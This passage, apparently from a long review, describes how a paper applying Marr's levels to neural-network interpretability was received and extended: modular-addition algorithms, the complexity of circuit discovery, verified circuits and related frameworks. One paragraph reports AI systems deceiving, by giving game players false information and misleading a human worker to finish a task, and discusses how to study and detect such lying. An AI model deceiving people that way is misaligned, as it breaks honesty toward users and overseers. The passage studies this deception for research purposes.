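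McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single algorithm. They compared it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. This works because 91 is 7 times 13. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to use, but the networks do something similar. They use several circles with different spacings, and each neuron responds to a group of answers that are close together on one of them. The right answer is where the groups overlap. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in MLPs and transformers of one to four layers. Their theory also implies that the number of spacings needs to grow only with the logarithm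 of the modulus, and the trained networks matched this.

In an appendix, they credit Vilas and colleagues with the idea of looking for invariances across levels and using each level to constrain the others, and say their approach reflects both. But they call such frameworks a "retrospective lens" and say they did not formally use them in the main analysis. They place their algorithm at Marr's computational level, but in Vilas and colleagues' scheme it would belong one level down, because the computational problem is modular addition itself. The study supports the advice to say at which level something is invariant, because networks can share a general procedure and differ in how they carry it out, but it is not evidence that the framework helps researchers find invariances.

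The same five researchers and two others went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and examined neurons in groups rather than singly. In both networks, the inputs to a group of first-layer neurons formed the same flat disc, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. They also proved that the clock's representation cannot arise in that layer if the neurons follow a simple wave pattern and treat the two numbers alike. Trained networks nearly always met these conditions, so the researchers concluded that the clock does not occur naturally. If this is right, Vilas and colleagues' example of rival mechanisms arose partly from looking at too few neurons at once, the kind of error they warn about in their section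 on levels of abstraction.

### The research agenda

Vilas and colleagues base their research agenda on gaps they find in earlier work. They want more studies that define capacities formally and analyse whether a system could compute them. They also want researchers to better understand the assumptions behind common methods and to produce mechanistic sketches that span all four levels. A sketch may have gaps as long as it can become part of a fuller explanation, and researchers should revise the other levels when one changes.

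They illustrate the gaps with abstract concepts, such as a category that covers both cats and dogs. Researchers have usually asked in which layer representations of such concepts appear. Vilas and colleagues would first define the capacity and work out which behaviours would be adequate evidence of it. They would then look for the steps that build the abstraction and ask whether these steps use different primitives from those used for concrete concepts, as research on the brain suggests. They also mention a proposal by Tomaso Poggio, Marr's co-author in 1976, to add levels for how a system learns and how evolution shaped that learning. They leave this to future work because the goals and constraints of biological learning don't carry over easily to AI training.

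A short impact statement describes how the framework might make AI safer. Developers could specify which capacities a system should or should not have, not just its behaviours. They could then check whether its algorithms are acceptable and how fragile its mechanisms are, and work out how to edit them. The paper demonstrates none of this, and the experiments on fact editing suggest that developers who locate a mechanism will not automatically know how to edit it.

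Vilas and colleagues are modest about these benefits. They write that other work is more urgent for making systems safer and more energy-efficient, such as curating training data better and using models responsibly given their carbon emissions. These measures address well-documented problems, whereas they call the contribution of inner interpretability "currently more speculative".

### How hard is it to find a circuit?

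Adolfi and Vilas took up part of the agenda with the computer scientist Todd Wareham. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) turns the questions researchers ask about circuits into precise computational problems and proves how hard many of them are. It mainly addresses the second item, the assumptions behind common methods, because it studies the researcher's search rather than the model's own capacities.

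A network with 300 neurons has more possible subsets than there are atoms in the observable universe, so a practical algorithm would have to avoid checking them all. If a problem is NP-hard, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The table gives the main results for MLPs treated neuron by neuron.

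| What the researcher wants to find | For particular inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A small circuit that gives the network's output by itself | Hard | Harder still |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | Hard | Hard |
| A small set whose activity, copied from one input, imposes that input's output on others | Hard | Hard |
| A small set that overlaps every circuit able to do the job | Hard | Hard |
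| Whether the output survives the loss of any few neurons from a chosen set | Hard, unless the set is small | Hard, unless the set and the number of input neurons are small |
| A working circuit with at least one part known to be indispensable | Tractable | Open |
| Neurons that respond to one group of inputs and not to another | Tractable | Open |

Restricting the search to networks with few layers does not remove the difficulty. For the first four problems, Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out efficient algorithms that come reliably close to the best answer, under several definitions of "close". The first problem is harder when the circuit must work for all inputs, because the researcher must also make sure that no input breaks it. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set can fail outside it.

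The tractable circuit in the sixth row is "quasi-minimal", meaning that it works and one of its neurons is known to be indispensable, though many of the others may be superfluous. To find such a circuit, a researcher chooses a fixed order in which to remove neurons. The full network works and the empty one does not, so at some point removing a single neuron must break the behaviour. Repeatedly testing the halfway point of the remaining range locates such a neuron in about ten checks for a network of a thousand. The circuit consists of the neurons left just before that removal.

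Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular methods find quasi-minimal circuits. Their example is an automated method that Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, which removes a component whenever doing so changes the behaviour only slightly. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. That would explain both its successes and the unnecessary parts in its results. This explanation is plausible, but other causes, such as too few test inputs, could produce the same faults, and the proofs cannot be used to determine the cause in a given experiment.

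Worst-case results like these rule out an efficient method that works for every network. They don't show that any particular trained network is hard to analyse, and training might produce networks whose structure makes the search easy. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, since existing methods often disagree or find unfaithful circuits. They consider worst-case analysis appropriate while so little is known about the structure of real networks. The results apply to transformers when researchers search the MLPs neuron by neuron, but not directly to a search among a few dozen whole modules.

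They also say that hardness "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks. For particular inputs, several of the hard problems can be translated into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that existing solvers often handle well in practice. Researchers can also look for easier targets, such as quasi-minimal circuits, or use the framework to design searches around larger units, such as key-value mechanisms.

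### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use verification software, which can prove that a statement about a network holds for every input in a continuous range. They joined each circuit to a copy of the full network and used the software to check that the two outputs stayed close for all small changes to an image. They compared this with the usual practice of checking a sample of inputs, removing parts step by step in the same way in both cases.

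On a network that recognises handwritten digits, only 19.2% of the circuits found by sampling stayed faithful throughout the range, compared with 100% of the verified circuits. The verified circuits were a little larger, averaging 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6, and each took about ten minutes to find, compared with a third of a second for sampling. On a set of small colour photographs, 46.5% of the sampled circuits and 100% of the verified ones stayed faithful, and verification took almost 50 minutes per circuit.

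Hadad and colleagues also show why "minimal" needs a careful definition. A circuit might have three parts, one that carries the right answer and two that cancel each other out. Removing any single part breaks it, but removing the cancelling pair together leaves a smaller circuit that works. They prove that step-by-step removal avoids this problem if adding parts to a faithful circuit can never make it unfaithful, and they identify guarantees that ensure this condition holds. To find the smallest circuit of all, they use a method that converges on the answer but may need an impractical number of steps in the worst case.

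None of this overturns the hardness results, and Hadad and colleagues build on them, adopting the quasi-minimal search as their fastest and weakest option. They show that on small vision networks a researcher can do the required computation and get a guarantee that covers only inputs near the chosen images. They acknowledge that verification remains limited for state-of-the-art models, and *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* likewise reports that proof-based methods still work only on small models.

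Such a guarantee also takes the circuit as given. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses another instability, in which the search itself returns a different circuit when the examples change. It cites a 2025 finding that just paraphrasing the prompts that define a behaviour markedly changes the circuits one method finds in transformers.

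## How did other researchers receive the paper?

Méloux and colleagues recommended the framework, and McCracken and colleagues credited it with two ideas, but neither team used it in its main analysis. Some other researchers independently made a similar proposal. Others designed a model around the four levels or criticised how the field, including this paper, describes its work.

### Similar proposals

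In August 2024, two months after the paper appeared online, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) published *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, which also recommends Marr's levels to AI researchers. In a footnote, they say that the paper by Vilas and colleagues came out while they were preparing their own for submission, and they take the coincidence as support for the approach. They call the two papers complementary because their own concentrates on methods and findings at each level, while Vilas and colleagues concentrate on the overall scientific approach. They also adopt the term "mutual constraints".

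Zhonghao He and colleagues use the three levels most cognitive scientists know, so they have no separate level for primitives. They suspect that a single study may be unable to address every level at once, and ask only that researchers state which level their main claim belongs to. Vilas and colleagues, by contrast, call sketches that span all four levels essential for progress. The looser rule is easier to follow, but if researchers followed only that rule, they could produce many single-level studies that nobody connects.

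He and colleagues use deception as their example. AI systems have given other players false information to win a game, and have misled a human worker to get a task done. At the computational level, they ask what deception achieves within a model's overall behaviour, how to define lying formally for an AI system, and when such a system could in theory lie. At the algorithmic level, they ask how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and how the two combine to determine its answer. At the implementation level, they ask which parts carry out the algorithm and whether the representations are in particular places or spread through the network. They observe that most research has addressed the implementation level, and that the computational level, which they think may matter most, remains underexplored.

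Vilas and colleagues would presumably begin with the same definition, but their distinction between behaviour and capacity would affect the experiment. A model that gives a false answer may be lying or just wrong, so the test would have to use questions that the model has been shown to know the answers to. They would also want a severe test of any proposed mechanism. Suppose a team finds a feature that is active whenever the model lies. The same feature might be active when the model reads about somebody else's lie. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists this confusion among the field's unsolved problems. A severe test would therefore include honest answers about liars. He and colleagues offer more tools for such a study, and Vilas and colleagues say more about when to believe its result, so "complementary" is a fair description.

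In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (August 2024), Davies and Khakzar also draw on Marr but do not cite Vilas et al. They compare interpretability to psychology in the 1960s, when researchers stopped explaining behaviour purely as responses to stimuli and began to study mental representations. They divide the field into semantic interpretation, the study of what a model represents, and algorithmic interpretation, the study of what operations it performs on those representations.

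They also explain that earlier applications of Marr's levels to machine learning were of little help here because they described how a network learns. For a network that plays video games, the computational problem was to choose the actions that earn the most reward, the algorithm was the training method, and the implementation was the software. Someone who applies the levels to the finished network without interpreting it can say only that its representations are lists of numbers and its algorithm is the entire calculation from input to output. This description fits every network, so it doesn't explain how any particular one works.

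Davies and Khakzar also warn that researchers who specify a whole algorithm before searching for it cannot find one that nobody has thought of. As far as they knew, researchers had found circuits in full-scale language models only in this way. The warning applies to Vilas and colleagues too, who propose an algorithm first and then look for it, and rely on exploratory bottom-up work to correct a wrong proposal.

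Ku and colleagues made another Marr-based proposal in 2025, again without citing the paper. Many of their methods study a model from the outside, because companies often keep the weights of leading models private. In one experiment, GPT-4 answered cautiously when asked directly whether women are poor at management, but when asked to match names with words, it often paired "Julia" with "home" and "wedding" and "Ben" with "office" and "salary". Vilas and colleagues say much less about models with private weights.

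Several groups had the same idea within a year, so a later study that mentions Marr's levels may not have been influenced by this paper. Their agreement also isn't strong evidence that the approach works, because many of these researchers already knew cognitive science or neuroscience well, and Marr's levels are standard in those fields.

### A model built on the four levels

Hong, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-ICE*, applied the framework directly. They work on image classification and name both Vilas and colleagues and He and colleagues as inspiration. Their computational problem is to predict what an image shows from a description of it in terms of concepts, such as "black legs" for a bird. Their algorithm has three steps:

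1. ConceptBinding adjusts the vector for each concept according to the patches of the image that match it.
2. Broadcast rewrites each patch as a weighted mixture of concepts.
3. ComputeLogit turns the rewritten patches into a score for each class.

The primitive for the first two steps is an attention operation. The implementation is a module that replaces the last layer of an existing vision network, which the team then trains.

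The module barely reduced accuracy. ResNet50, a standard network, scored 75.9% with the module and 76.1% without it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On a set of bird photographs, the module improved a vision transformer's accuracy from 87.7% to 90.3% when the team supplied concept labels during training, and to 90.1% when they did not. The module also scores each concept's contribution. For one patch of a photograph of a Brandt's cormorant, "black legs" scored 0.66 and "grey legs" 0.31. To check such scores, the team removed concepts in order of importance, and accuracy fell faster than when they removed concepts at random.

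This is a different task from the one Vilas and colleagues intended. Hong and colleagues know the algorithm because they wrote it, and the network that feeds the module is no easier to interpret than before. They also use the names of the levels loosely. For the algorithmic level, they show that the concept vectors become more distinct during training, which describes how the model learns rather than the steps it takes afterwards. For the implementation level, they map where each concept appears in the photograph instead of which parts of the network detect it. The study shows that engineers can use the four headings to plan an interpretable model, but it does not test whether the headings help anyone explain an existing one.

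### Inner workings and behaviour

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, cite the paper among several works that present mechanistic interpretability as the study of "inner" workings, in contrast to approaches that study observable behaviour. They call this contrast "at best, misleading". Philosophers of mechanistic explanation hold that the search for a mechanism usually begins with a careful description of the phenomenon, and that behaviour still provides evidence afterwards. For instance, where a system fails can suggest what kind of algorithm it runs.

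The criticism applies more to some other work in the field than to this paper. Vilas and colleagues contrast inner interpretability with research that attributes a model's behaviour to features of the input or the training data. They say that researchers must "define and thoroughly characterize the phenomena to be explained" before explaining them, and they cite Carl Craver, one of the philosophers on whom Williams and colleagues rely. They also want experiments on how reliable a capacity is and when it fails.

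Williams and colleagues go further in one respect, because they want researchers to look for behavioural signatures of particular algorithms. In an example from Ku and colleagues, a system that processes several objects at once, using the same representations of colour and shape for all of them, should sometimes mix them up and report a red circle after seeing a red square and a blue circle. People and vision-language models both make this mistake. The models make it more often when the objects share features in ways that make them easy to confuse, which gives researchers a clue about how the models process a scene before anyone examines a neuron. Vilas and colleagues are right to stress that a capacity alone cannot reveal the algorithm, but a detailed record of errors can still rule out many candidates.

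### Is there one right way to divide a network?

Williams and colleagues also object to what they call the "One True Decomposition", the assumption that a network has a single natural set of parts for researchers to find. On this point they name other works, including *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, which refers to "true" features, and one by Sharkey and colleagues, which refers to carving networks "at their joints".

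The assumption affects how researchers interpret their results. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-describes a model's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. The researcher chooses the list's length, and in a longer list a single feature may split into several finer ones. A feature for cities, for example, might become separate features for capitals and ports. Researchers have no principled way to decide which list is right, and many regard this as a fault in the method. Williams and colleagues reply that there may be no single right list. A biologist can study an organ, a cell or a molecule, and each has its own mechanism. Which level matters in a model depends on whether the researcher wants to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception.

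It is harder to tell whether Vilas and colleagues hold the view under attack. They write that neuroscientists must discover "the right level of abstraction" for the basic parts of the brain, which sounds like that view. But they also say that complete explanations can exist at several levels of abstraction, each ignoring details that matter at another. Their call for a "more pluralistic process" is a call to combine top-down and bottom-up research, not to accept several decompositions.

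The main difference is that Vilas and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well the parts of the network match the primitives of a cognitive theory, whereas Williams and colleagues would judge it by how well the parts serve the purpose at hand. For example, an engineer who needs to detect deception might do well with a coarse division that matches none of the theory's primitives.

Pluralism is a good answer to feature splitting, because a coarse description and a fine one can both be true. It is less helpful when two explanations at the same scale predict different results, which may be true of some of the thousands of explanations that Méloux and colleagues found. Researchers then still need a test that can rule out one of them.

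### From observations to mechanisms

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) want to specify what each kind of evidence allows a researcher to conclude. In a single sentence on earlier attempts, they call the paper by Vilas and colleagues a "high-level conceptual framework" and say that there is still no general logic for getting from results to mechanistic claims. They too draw their lessons from neuroscience, and most of their principles (five, plus a preliminary one about measurement) have a close counterpart in the earlier paper.

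| Principle in Hu and colleagues | Closest advice in Vilas and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Remember that every inference depends on how one measures | Study the assumptions behind common methods |
| Treat the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis | Justify the level of abstraction instead of inheriting it |
| Separate the information a network contains from the information it uses | Do not let words such as "encode" stand in for an activity |
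| Separate a part's causal effect from its role | Do not stop at locating a part |
| Find out how the parts depend on one another | Break the mechanism down into steps |
| Look for what stays the same, then reconsider the starting point | Test invariances and revise all the levels together |

Hu and colleagues add most to the third row. In human vision, researchers can read the category of an object from activity in much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. The sample predictions about factual recall concern only a layer's weights, so they also leave open whether later computations use the information. Hu and colleagues want researchers to remove or change the information and check whether later computations change as expected.

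They are also more specific about interventions. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts the bird's singing at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden effect came partly from the shock to other circuits, so it did not show what the region itself does. Language models pose a different problem, because later components can partly compensate when a researcher switches off an attention head.

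Comparing several interventions can be more informative. While a mouse waits to move, activity on both sides of its motor cortex predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to the earlier pattern. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Each side can evidently maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which neither experiment could have shown alone.

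Vilas and colleagues give fewer instructions of this kind, so "high-level" is a reasonable label. But they cover two things that Hu and colleagues largely leave out: how to define the capacity formally and analyze whether the network could compute it, and how demanding a test should be. The logic is still missing in the sense that the newer principles specify which question to ask next, but not how much evidence is enough to answer it.

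### The laboratories and the field's agenda

The review that Sharkey and colleagues published in January 2025 comes close to a common agenda for the field. Its authors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many smaller organisations and universities. Several of them wrote studies that Vilas and colleagues build on, including Mor Geva, who worked on key-value memories. The review cites Räuker's survey and Davies and Khakzar, but not Vilas and colleagues. At least one of its authors, Stephen Casper, probably knew the Vilas paper, since he also co-wrote Räuker's survey and the article in which He and colleagues welcomed the Vilas paper.

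In the review, Sharkey and colleagues nevertheless ask for some of the same things. They want more networks with known mechanisms, so that researchers can check their methods, and "stress tests" that would expose a convincing but false explanation. They also ask how to describe networks more coarsely and how to build higher-level abstractions on top of small components.

But their account of reverse engineering begins by dividing the network into parts, without first defining the capacity to be explained. Researchers then describe what the parts do and test the descriptions. Vilas and colleagues found no agreement on what it means to understand a network, whereas this account defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. By that standard, an explanation with gaps at two of the four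 levels could be good enough.

Their reason for starting with the parts, that AI models may solve problems in ways no human would, is also an objection to borrowing from cognitive science. People add numbers by carrying digits, but one small transformer learned to do modular addition with waves, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. A list of primitives drawn from human cognition probably would not have included it. Vilas and colleagues can answer that their primitives may emerge in training and need not be human ones, but researchers would then have to discover them from the bottom up.

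*Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey from January 2026, suggests that the integration Vilas et al. called for had not yet happened. It lists links with cognitive science among the field's future directions and calls the move from isolated, low-level analyses to explanations of whole systems a "key priority".
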